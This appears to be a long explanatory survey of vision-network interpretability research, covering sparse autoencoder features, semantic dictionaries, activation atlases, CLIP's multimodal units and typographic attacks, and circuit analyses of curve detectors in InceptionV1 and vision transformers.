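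*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger gap in CLIP. The paper's score for a neuron is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight for pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. In every layer tested, the best of CLIP's own neurons scored only 0.01. The best features from one common type of sparse autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the dictionary was no larger than the layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as large.

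These are the highest scores in each layer, not averages, and a bigger dictionary has more chances to contain one excellent feature. The formula also puts ordinary neurons at a disadvantage because it rescales each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1. If a neuron's values centre on zero, a typical image ends up near 0.5 and still contributes to the score. If ten koala images were at 1 and 990 other images were at 0.5, pairs of koala images would carry less than 0.04% of the total weight, even though the neuron responded most to koalas. A sparse feature is exactly 0 for most images, so nearly all the weight goes to the images that activate it.

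The score tracks people's judgments of how focused sets of strongly activating images are. In a study, 71 people chose the more focused set, and their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% for pairs with the closest scores to 94% for pairs with scores furthest apart. These results support using the score to rank features, but they don't support the size of the gap it gives between neurons and sparse features.

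In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared units with learned directions in experiments with people. According to their later paper, this work showed that studying only units can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues still described the evidence on sparse autoencoders as inconclusive (*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). They cite three studies as finding sparse features clearer than neurons, but those studies examined language and protein models, not vision models. Other studies found the features unstable or fragile.

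Chiaburu and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures of quality agree with each other. For each feature, a language model read captions of image patches along with the feature's activations and wrote an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations for other images. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This score did not correlate with the established measures, including the one from the CLIP study, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A sparse autoencoder that scores better on one measure may therefore score no better on another.

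*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a clear theme in the images that most strongly activate a sparse feature may not show that the feature affects the output. The same problem arises with units, so researchers intervene on sparse features much as they remove units.

*SALVE* did this with a ResNet-18 trained to recognize ten kinds of object. The method found a feature for churches and weakened the final-layer weights in proportion to how much the feature contributed to each unit. This reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. Suppressing a feature for towers made the network worse at recognizing petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but hardly affected churches, perhaps because the network can also recognize churches by their steeples or stained glass.

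The features came from the layer just before the output, where a direction for each of ten classes is relatively easy to find. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more of the features were shared and the side effects were larger. An editing method that did not use the sparse features also reduced accuracy on the target class to near zero, with few side effects. The experiment therefore shows that the features affect the network's outputs, but not that they give more precise control than other methods.

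## Reading whole layers and models: the Distill essays

By the end of 2017, researchers could make a picture for every unit in InceptionV1, but the pictures did not explain how the network handled a particular photograph. A picture of a floppy ear does not show whether the unit is active on that photograph, or whether its activity makes the answer "labrador retriever" more likely. There are also too many pictures to study, since the network has thousands of units. *Feature Visualization* says that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. The open problems it lists include how units interact and which of them are most meaningful.

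### Replacing numbers with pictures

Google researchers published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in Distill four months later. The essay starts with all the activations that one photograph produces in one layer. Layer mixed4c, for example, applies its 512 units at 14 × 14 positions, which gives about 100,000 numbers. Google noted when announcing the essay that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means nothing even to an expert.

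The researchers therefore replaced each number with the unit's feature visualization and sorted the pictures by activation. They called this a semantic dictionary. At a position on a dog's head, the top pictures might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur. They preferred pictures to written labels because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear units that a single label would not distinguish, though they seem to differ in how long and droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it.

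### Following one photograph to its class

The essay's main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. For each position in a layer, the researchers synthesized an image to represent the combination of activations there. They arranged these images in a grid and made them larger where the activations were stronger. The grids for early layers show edges, and those for later layers show textures and three-dimensional shapes, then ears, snouts, heads and legs.

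The grids show what the network detects, but not which detections affect its answer. To find that out, the researchers estimated how much an activation a contributes to a class logit z:

attribution = a × ∂z/∂a.

A unit's contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. Suppose a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4 at the puppy's head. If raising the activation by 1 would add 0.5 to the "labrador retriever" logit and subtract 0.25 from the "tiger cat" logit, the unit contributes 2 to "labrador retriever" and −1 to "tiger cat".

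One can add up these contributions by position or by unit. The table shows invented contributions to "labrador retriever".

| | Ear unit | Fur unit | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Puppy's back | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total for the unit | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The totals by position show that the head matters most, but not that this is mainly because of the ear. The totals by unit rank fur above the ear but don't show where either one is. The researchers acknowledged that both kinds of total can miss important information.

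"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" compares the evidence for "labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" in layer mixed4d, using a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. It shows pictures of the units that contributed most to either class, with the net evidence from each, and readers can point to a unit to see where in the photograph it is active. The floppy-ear unit counts in favour of "labrador retriever". The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so readers can trace the ear unit back to the units in an earlier layer that contributed to it.

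To remove noise from the maps by position, the researchers altered the gradient. At each max-pooling step, they divided the gradient among all the inputs in proportion to their activations, instead of sending it only to the largest, and they cancelled the checkerboard pattern. This makes the maps easier to read, but they are no longer based on exact derivatives of what the network computes.

Hundreds of units are still too many to take in at once. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization to divide the photograph's activations into a few groups, each with a picture and a map of where it is active. Factorizing the activations emphasizes what the network detected, while factorizing the attributions emphasizes what led to its answer. The groups fit only one photograph, so every new photograph needs its own. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that such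 factorization is no longer a predominant way to break down language models. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need new groups for each input because it uses the same dictionary for all of them.

### Demonstrations without a test

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* demonstrates its displays on chosen photographs but does not test whether the displays help anyone predict or correct the network's behavior. The researchers called the displays speculative and ended the essay by discussing whether to trust them.

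One of the researchers' concerns was whether a unit means the same thing in every image. For a polysemantic unit, such as the one for cats and cars, a semantic dictionary could show a cat when the photograph contains only a car. The researchers chose InceptionV1 because its units seemed unusually meaningful. It later ranked first in the automated comparison of networks, which supports that impression and also suggests that the same displays would be harder to read for other networks.

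Their other concern was attribution. Suppose a class score is the product of an ear unit's activation, 2, and a snout unit's activation, 3. The score is 6, but the formula credits each unit with 6, or 12 in total. If the ear unit is switched on first, it adds nothing and the snout unit then adds 6. In the opposite order, the ear unit gets all the credit. The researchers call this dependence on order path dependence. They argued that it is not a problem between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output is more consistent than attribution to pixels.

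Later researchers tried to measure the links between layers. *Visual Concept Connectome* (2024) states that existing methods could not quantify how a concept that is spread over several units in one layer affects a concept in another.

### A map of a million activations

A semantic dictionary describes one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, instead mapped the combinations of activations that occur across a large dataset. They compared single units to letters and these combinations to words. Their procedure has five steps:

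1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1.
2. For each photograph, record the activations of all the units in one layer at one random position, avoiding the edges.
3. Arrange the million lists of activations in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar lists close together.
4. Lay a grid over this arrangement and average the lists in each cell.
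5. Synthesize an image for each average, and use attribution to estimate which classes it supports.

For the last step, let v be the average for a cell and h the activations that the synthesized image produces. The usual target is the dot product h · v, but this can reward an image for activating the wrong units strongly as long as it also activates the right ones. Carter and colleagues got better images by maximizing

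(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which multiplies the dot product by the nth power of the cosine similarity. Suppose v is (1, 0) and n is 1. An image with activations (4, 3) has a dot product of 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, so it scores 3.2. An image with activations (3.5, 0) scores 3.5. The plain dot product would favour (4, 3), even though much of that activity is in a unit that v leaves out.

Across the atlas for mixed4c, the pictures change from animal heads to fur, then to legs standing on the ground, bare ground, beaches and open water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. Some pictures of water support the classes "starfish" or "hippopotamus" although no animal appears in them. Sand and water appear in separate pictures in this layer and both support "sandbar", but by mixed5b a single picture combines them.

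The atlas shows only what the sampled photographs contain, and its layout depends on the settings. If a cell is too large, averaging can hide an important feature. Researchers also can't easily compare the atlases of two networks, because similar features appear in unrelated places. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the activations with standard clustering methods, but rejected the results because the images looked worse to them. They therefore chose their method partly for the clarity of its pictures, as researchers did with the constraints on feature visualization.

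### Pasting baseballs onto whales

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes, with pictures placed further to one side the more they favour that class. Three comparisons contained something unexpected:

- On the "scuba diver" side of a comparison with "snorkel" was a round, shiny metal object that most strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use the same detector for locomotives and air tanks.
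- On the "great white shark" side of a comparison with "grey whale" was something like a baseball. Its red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth.
- On the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan" were noodles. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs simply showed noodles in woks more often.

The locomotive and the baseball look like the things the network confuses them with, whereas noodles only tend to appear alongside woks. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, an announcement by two of the researchers, compares the noodle error to problems of fairness and bias, because the network relies on something that correlates with the right answer but does not cause it.

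Each picture suggested a prediction the researchers could test on photographs. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They also pasted sets of ten sample patches into 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, or about half when the researchers picked the best corner and size for each one. According to OpenAI, noodles succeeded 45% of the time and some other objects up to 93%.

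The researchers compared the objects with patches of random noise to check that the objects were not just covering up evidence for the original class. The success rates show that people can use an atlas to find real errors, which is stronger evidence than a clear picture. The rates don't show how often an atlas leads to a correct prediction, because the researchers had picked promising comparisons. The researchers acknowledged that many comparisons suggest no object to try, that some pictures suggest objects that have no effect, and that they had tested only one network.

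In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) searched for such errors without needing a person to interpret images. For each pair of classes, their program used an image generator to make ten synthetic patches that fooled the classifier. It then searched 265,457 natural images for the 300 whose activations were most similar to those of the patches, and kept the ten that best fooled the classifier when pasted into photographs.

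The program found working patches for all nine ImageNet examples known from earlier research, three of them from the atlas work. In most cases it found objects similar to the original ones. It then searched 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confused. For 963 of these pairs, the best patch had a success rate of at least 50%. Between ten types of clothing and ten traffic-related classes, only one patch in 1,000 did as well. Pasted objects therefore seem to work mainly between similar classes, such as the pairs in the atlas essay.

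Feature visualization can also miss an error of this kind. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) used a method inspired by earlier work of this type to look for something that would make a network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but found nothing useful. The paper's own method, which takes the original photographs into account, produced a working patch.

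### Atlases of tissue and of single features

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether experts can read an atlas. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, they studied a transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. Four pathologists named the tissue or cancer in real images, in synthesized images of whole classes, and in the pictures from activation atlases. The researchers measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

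For nine types of tissue, agreement was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas pictures and 0.31 on class images. Atlas pictures may have done better than class images because they are optimized to match activations from real tissue, while class images are optimized to maximize a logit. Agreement on atlas pictures was 0.82 for broad groups of cancers but only 0.11 for finer subclasses.

The atlas did not necessarily cause the low figure, since the classes that overlapped in it were also the ones the pathologists disagreed about when they looked at real images. High agreement does not prove that the pictures are faithful either. Gustav and colleagues state that they measured whether experts interpret the pictures consistently, not whether the pictures explain how the network reaches its decisions.

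Other researchers have made atlases of single features. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) uses attributions instead of activations to map the different ways images excite or inhibit one feature. In *VISTA*, White (2024) mapped inputs to a sparse autoencoder feature in a language model. According to an automated description, the feature responded to references to muscles. One cluster on the map fitted this description, but another contained words that share only part of their spelling, such as "mustache", "mushroom" and "mystical".

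### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from images and their captions on the internet, whereas ImageNet classifiers learn from photographs and a fixed list of labels. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its matching caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a written description of each class and chooses the best match.

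In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image side of CLIP, mainly in a medium-sized version of the model. One unit in its final convolutional layer responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the written word "spider". Other units respond to similarly varied images of a particular emotion, region, holiday or brand. Goh and colleagues call these units multimodal, although the input is always an image, even when it shows writing.

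For each unit, the researchers looked at feature visualizations, dataset examples and the English words that activated it most when shown as images. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic but had aspects they could interpret, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. With so small a sample, the true share of interpretable units could be from 64% to 88%. The researchers made these judgments themselves and did not test whether anyone could predict a unit's activation on a new image.

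"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" studied a few units across their whole range of activations. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, the researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Images that activated the unit less strongly included associates such as Mike Pence. These figures show how often images that strongly activate the unit are related to Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump the unit misses.

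A unit for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would have missed this.

### The comparison with cells in the brain

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described cells in the human brain that responded to particular people. One responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. Goh and colleagues compared this cell with the Spider-Man unit and with a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people. The InceptionV1 unit responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings or text.

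The cell and the CLIP unit resemble each other in what they respond to, but this doesn't show that they developed in the same way or play the same role. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* distinguishes the units from "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that each respond very specifically to one person or idea, because the CLIP units also respond to loosely associated things. The researchers also thought the name "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into the units, and preferred to think of them as topic detectors.

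Most people and places that CLIP recognizes have no unit of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often tell when a personal photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city. They also could not break this recognition down into units for ideas such as "California" and "city". A catalogue of units therefore leaves out some of what the network can recognize.

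### Connecting the units to CLIP's answers

To find out how CLIP uses these units, Goh and colleagues approximated the match between an image and a text as

logit = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where x lists the activations of the image units, t lists the numbers that represent the text, and W is a matrix of weights. For any given text, Wt contains one weight for each image unit. The text "I feel bored", for instance, gives large weights to a unit for relaxation and a unit for grumpiness.

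The approximation ignores where things are in the image, so the researchers tested it. For each emotion they published, they raised the activation of the most heavily weighted unit on a blank image and confirmed that the logit for that emotion rose. This is direct evidence that the units affect the answer. However, the researchers edited the published combinations by hand, removing units that responded to fragments of spelling.

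They also trained a simple ImageNet classifier on the units, using only about three per class. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. That is poor by current standards but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing, so individual units carry a lot of information about the classes.

A single synthesized image cannot show a face, a drawing and a word clearly at the same time. The researchers therefore combined feature visualization with attribution to draw one theme at a time. They first trained a simple classifier on a lower layer to tell images of the theme, such as faces, from ordinary photographs. If g(x) stands for the activations of that layer on image x, f for the rest of the calculation up to the unit, and w for the classifier's weights, the search maximizes

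f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the bracket contains each lower activation times its gradient, the same attribution as in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. If letters have no effect on a unit, their gradient is zero, so adding them to the image does not increase this term. Using wᵀg(x) instead would favor letters whether or not the unit responded to them, and the researchers found that it gave much worse images. The researchers still chose the themes, so a clear picture of a face does not show that the unit responds mainly to faces.

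### Labels that override the picture

If a unit responds to both an object and its name, a written word might change CLIP's answer. Goh and colleagues tested this by writing a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in the same places each time. They counted a success when the top answer changed to the intended class. The table shows the results for a classifier trained on CLIP's activations. This classifier had labelled 74.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

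| Written text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking at what text activated the units. The piggy-bank unit also responded to "price" and "cheap". These successes show that the unit descriptions can predict errors. The researchers found "shark" by trying short class names until some worked, so the table shows the effect of well-chosen words rather than typical ones. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

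These answers may not all be mistakes. A photograph of a chihuahua with "pizza" written all over it does contain the word, and the classifier had to choose a single class. But when Goh and colleagues asked CLIP for the colour in which a word was printed, it made many errors if the word named a different colour. People are also less accurate, and slower, when the word and colour differ, which is known as the Stroop effect. Unlike people, CLIP cannot take more time over a harder image.

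OpenAI also reported troubling associations. One unit linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues noted that a unit for a sensitive topic does not by itself make a network's answers prejudiced, but they regarded such units as a warning sign.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) confirmed that units of this kind can affect a model's output. It found multimodal units in language models that had been given images, and removed concepts from the models' captions by changing the units' activations. *SCAM* (2025) found that misleading words in real photographs still misled newer models. Words added by computer misled them about as much as real ones, which supports the method Goh and colleagues used for their measurements.

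*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes a way to make CLIP less sensitive to text without retraining it. The method improved performance by up to 19.6% on a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading words, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. The researchers also released less text-sensitive versions of CLIP for uses where safety matters.

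## From visualized features to circuits

Attribution estimates how much a unit contributes to the answer for one photograph. The weights between layers are the same for every photograph, so they describe how the network computes a unit's activation in general. In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain units in terms of their weights. A group at OpenAI started a series of Distill essays on such explanations in 2020, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the program in *Zoom In*. They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Many of the circuits they studied have fewer than a dozen features.

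### The claims of *Zoom In*

The essay makes three claims, which the researchers called speculative:

- **Features** are the fundamental units of neural networks. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is often a single unit, and researchers can rigorously study and understand it.
- **Circuits** form when weights connect features, and researchers can study and understand these too.
- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks.

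Pictures provide the most support for the claim about features. A synthesized image and a set of dataset examples can suggest that a unit detects curves, but showing that it responds to all kinds of curves and little else requires more tests. Testing the claim about circuits requires examining the weights, because no picture of a unit shows how the network computes its activation.

Similar pictures from two networks suggest universality but can't establish it. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could have highly correlated activations and still be different features. Olah and colleagues wanted to see the same weights connecting the same features in several networks, and admitted that their own evidence was anecdotal. They had found two families of simple features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. High-low frequency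 detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other.

### Seven kinds of evidence about curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in mixed3b, each of which responds to curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Most of the field already accepted that networks have edge detectors, but many doubted the reported detectors for heads or cars, so the researchers chose curves, which are only a modest step beyond edges. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are only a few layers from the pixels.

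*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these units detect curves. The table matches each one with a doubt that it helps to answer.

| Evidence | Result | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | Activation maximization always produced curves, even with a diversity term | The top photographs may share something that merely accompanies curves |
| Dataset examples | The strongest showed curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones showed flatter or tilted curves | A synthesized image may lie outside the unit's normal range |
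| Drawn stimuli | Simple drawn curves excited the units, but straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly | The constraints may have put the curve into the synthesized image |
| Joint tuning | As researchers rotated a photograph, one unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose | The maximum does not show how a unit responds to anything else |
| Weights into the unit | They build a curve from lines and simpler curves | The unit may have a second cause that no image has revealed |
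| Weights out of the unit | Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces draw on it | A synthesized image would be the same whatever the unit is for |
| Hand-written replacement | Units with weights set by hand respond much like the originals | The account of the weights may leave out something essential |

Many of the photographs that most excite unit 379, one of the ten, show clocks, but a drawn curve also excites it without a clock. Someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector.

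### Measuring one unit across its range

Unit 379 is active in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. To find out what activates it at different strengths, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images, drawn in equal numbers from each part of the unit's activation range, without seeing their activations. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", which meant a curve more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred angle. Strong activations reliably came from curves, but many images without an obvious curve also activated the unit weakly.

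Weak activations are so common that curves make up only a small share of the cases in which the unit is active. The researchers therefore also weighted each case by the size of its activation. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 in 9% of cases and of 20 in 0.5%, the weak activations contribute 0.09 to its average and the strong ones 0.10, just over half the total. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

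Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. The researchers then visualized which units in the previous layer had affected unit 379, and these pictures showed subtle curves in many of the "unrelated" images. However, they made the pictures with feature visualization, which may have made the curves look clearer than they were. They did not estimate what share of all curves the unit misses, because labelling errors would have dominated the result.

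Drawn stimuli gave a cleaner test, and the best drawn curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. To check that the units were not responding to just any shape in the right orientation, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them into arcs. The units responded more strongly as the shapes became rounder.

The same experiments showed that the detectors are fragile, since barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The experiments also revealed two large gaps, and some smaller ones, in the range of angles the ten units cover. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help fill these gaps.

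### Pictures as names for weights

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a talk, compares a network to a computer program in which nobody knows what the variables stand for. Beyond the first layer, understanding a weight requires knowing what the units at both ends detect. The researchers therefore used feature visualizations as names for units. A picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409" and gives more information about the unit.

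Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* how to lay out the weights between two convolutional layers. Each weight has four coordinates: horizontal position, vertical position, input unit and output unit. Choosing one input unit and one output unit leaves a small grid of weights, which can be printed between pictures of the two units. The researchers usually print only the grids with the largest weights.

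One of these grids, five positions wide and five high, links a curve detector to a simpler curve detector in the previous layer. If both units prefer the same angle, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, with zeros and small negative weights around it. The later unit's activation therefore rises when short pieces of curve lie end to end along the arc. If the earlier unit prefers the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative. Across curve detectors, the whole pattern rotates with the preferred angle.

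These grids are approximate. InceptionV1 compresses the channels, applies a ReLU, and then applies the larger filter, but the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU. They use the same shortcut to connect units several layers apart, where the results can be misleading.

Multiplying weights through a ReLU layer can hide one unit's effect on another. For example, boundary detectors respond to a change between fine detail and smooth areas in either direction. Suppose a fine-detail unit has a weight of 1 to high-low frequency detector A and −1 to detector B, and a boundary unit adds A and B. Multiplying the weights through gives 1 − 1 = 0, as though fine detail had no effect on the boundary unit. But if the fine-detail unit's activation is 3, the ReLU leaves A at 3 and sets B to 0, so the boundary unit's activation is 3.

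### Windows above, wheels below

One unit in mixed4c detects cars. Its weights from window detectors are positive near the top of the filter, and its weights from wheel detectors are positive near the bottom. In a simplified version with two positions, windows have a weight of 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels have the reverse. If the window detector has an activation of 3 at the top and the wheel detector has an activation of 3 at the bottom, the total is 3 + 3 = 6. An upside-down car gives −6, which the ReLU turns into 0.

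Activation maximization could show that windows and wheels both excite this unit. The weights also show that their arrangement matters, which synthesized images often leave unclear. They also show which earlier units this one relies on, so a researcher can examine the wheel detector's weights in the same way and work back towards the pixels.

Voss and colleagues also applied feature visualization to the weights. At each position in the filter, the weights from all the input units form a direction in the earlier layer, and activation maximization can produce an image of that direction. For the car unit, this produces a grid with windows in the upper images and wheels in the lower ones. The method fails if one position responds to several very different things, because a single image cannot separate them.

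In the layer after the car unit, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars. Olah and colleagues took this as evidence that polysemantic units are not simply a failure to tell two things apart, because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them. They called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves units.

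Another circuit runs through four layers and detects dogs' heads. It has mirrored pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other before later units combine them. Reading the weights this way lets researchers predict what will happen if they change them. Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

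### What the program inherited

The circuits researchers adopted both InceptionV1 and the tools from earlier feature visualization work. By 2020 they had analysed thousands of the network's units, and Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 out of roughly 10,000 quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. According to the slides, nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. InceptionV1's units later proved unusually easy to predict, so work on this network may have made understanding units look easier than it usually is.

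They also started from single units, although their definition of a feature allows any direction. Starting from single units makes polysemantic units a serious obstacle. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for up to 25 relationships, which nobody can consider one at a time.

Each unit also has many small weights. Voss and colleagues did not know how much these matter but suspected that they could be important for polysemantic units. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) approaches this problem by automatically removing connections, in search of a sparse set that still gives roughly the same activations for one chosen feature.

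### Does agreement between methods answer the critics?

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, months before Borowski and colleagues ran the first careful test of whether synthesized images help people predict how a unit responds. The program was using these images to label thousands of units before anyone had measured how reliable the images were. Later that year, Leavitt and Morcos objected to this kind of reliance on intuition. More recently, Zhou and colleagues criticized both regularized images and rankings of photographs, which can keep returning a few extreme patterns that are not typical of the feature.

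The circuits researchers answered that they did not depend on any one method. Cammarata and colleagues argued that if every way of examining a unit leads to the same conclusion, they are unlikely to have missed something big. *Zoom In* adds that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Agreement between methods is convincing only if they can go wrong independently, and some of these methods share sources of error. The pictures that revealed faint curves in "unrelated" photographs came from feature visualization, so they have the same faults. Reading the weights also depends partly on pictures, because the researchers used them to name many of the earlier units. The tests with drawn curves and rotated photographs avoid these faults because they use no gradient search or regularizer.

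For curve detectors, the strongest evidence is the hand-written replacement. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, from the pixels up to the curve detectors. According to *Curve Circuits* (2021), these artificial units approximate the natural ones for drawn curves of many radii and angles. If the account of the weights had left out something essential, the artificial detectors would probably not have worked. The comparison doesn't rule out that the natural units occasionally respond to something other than curves. Still, it is good evidence that they detect curves, and it doesn't depend on synthesized images.

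Few units have received as much attention as curve detectors. The researchers expected to spend a week on them and spent months. For other units, they considered agreement between a synthesized image and a set of dataset examples strong evidence, and thought it was usually enough to understand a unit's main function. The critics' objection is much stronger for these units, because both kinds of image mostly show what activates a unit most strongly, and in later experiments people who had seen such images predicted moderate activations poorly.

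High-low frequency detectors give the program some support because researchers did not expect to find them and were confused by them at first. Researchers' expectations are therefore a less likely explanation for this family than for curves or dogs' heads. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts the family with curve detectors, which researchers already knew from animals' visual cortex.

### Later checks on InceptionV1

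In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested whether an automatic method would find the same properties people had found by hand. They collected a million lists of activations from each of InceptionV1's first two layers and used independent component analysis, a statistical method that separates mixed signals, to extract 16 directions per layer. They then synthesized a series of images along each direction.

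The researchers had expected seven properties based on the earlier hand-made catalogue, such as the angle and spacing of stripes and the contrast between green and purple. The method found all seven in both layers. But the researchers judged each series by eye, and warned that people notice the changes they are hoping for. The study also covered only the first two layers, so it did not test the curve detectors, which come later.

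*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) re-examined curve detection using sparse autoencoders. Some of the directions the autoencoders found closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles in the gaps between them. Gorton confirmed this with drawn curves, as in the 2020 study, so the result doesn't depend on synthesized images.

The sparse autoencoder also split one of the double curve units, mainly into two single-curve features and a weaker feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that this double-curve feature resulted from a flaw in the method and trained two more sparse autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the single-curve features' maximum activations rose, which fits this suspicion.

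These findings support the idea that InceptionV1 represents curves at many angles, but they count against using single units to list its features. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic test. Gorton also assumed at first that each feature would stay within one branch, the part of a module that uses filters of a particular size. When Gorton trained on all the branches of mixed3b together, many features were spread across them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their positive weight in a single branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues to study this question in the same 2014 network.

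Gorton also found that the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a feature visualization library, differed slightly from the original in one normalization step. This changed the network's behaviour significantly, so results from that copy may not apply exactly to the network that the circuits researchers studied.

### Circuits in vision transformers

The best recent evidence for universality comes from vision transformers, a different type of network. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In one transformer, they found a family of curve detectors that together cover all angles. They also traced how that transformer computes a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines combine into a simple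 curve detector, and lines and simple curves combine into the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order.

The researchers interpreted the features using real images instead of synthesized ones. For each feature, they looked at the photographs that activated it most, along with the most active patches and classes. The patches and classes made the features much easier to interpret than the photographs alone did, especially in the early layers, where a feature may respond to a corner within a single patch.

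They then tested the circuits by keeping only the selected features and measuring how much of the original class score remained. For example, if the score is 2 with every feature removed, 12 with the full network and 11 with only the circuit, the circuit recovers 9 of the 10 points, or 90%. In the transformer trained on labelled photographs, circuits of sparse features recovered 94.1% on average over different circuit sizes, and circuits of single units recovered 61.4%.

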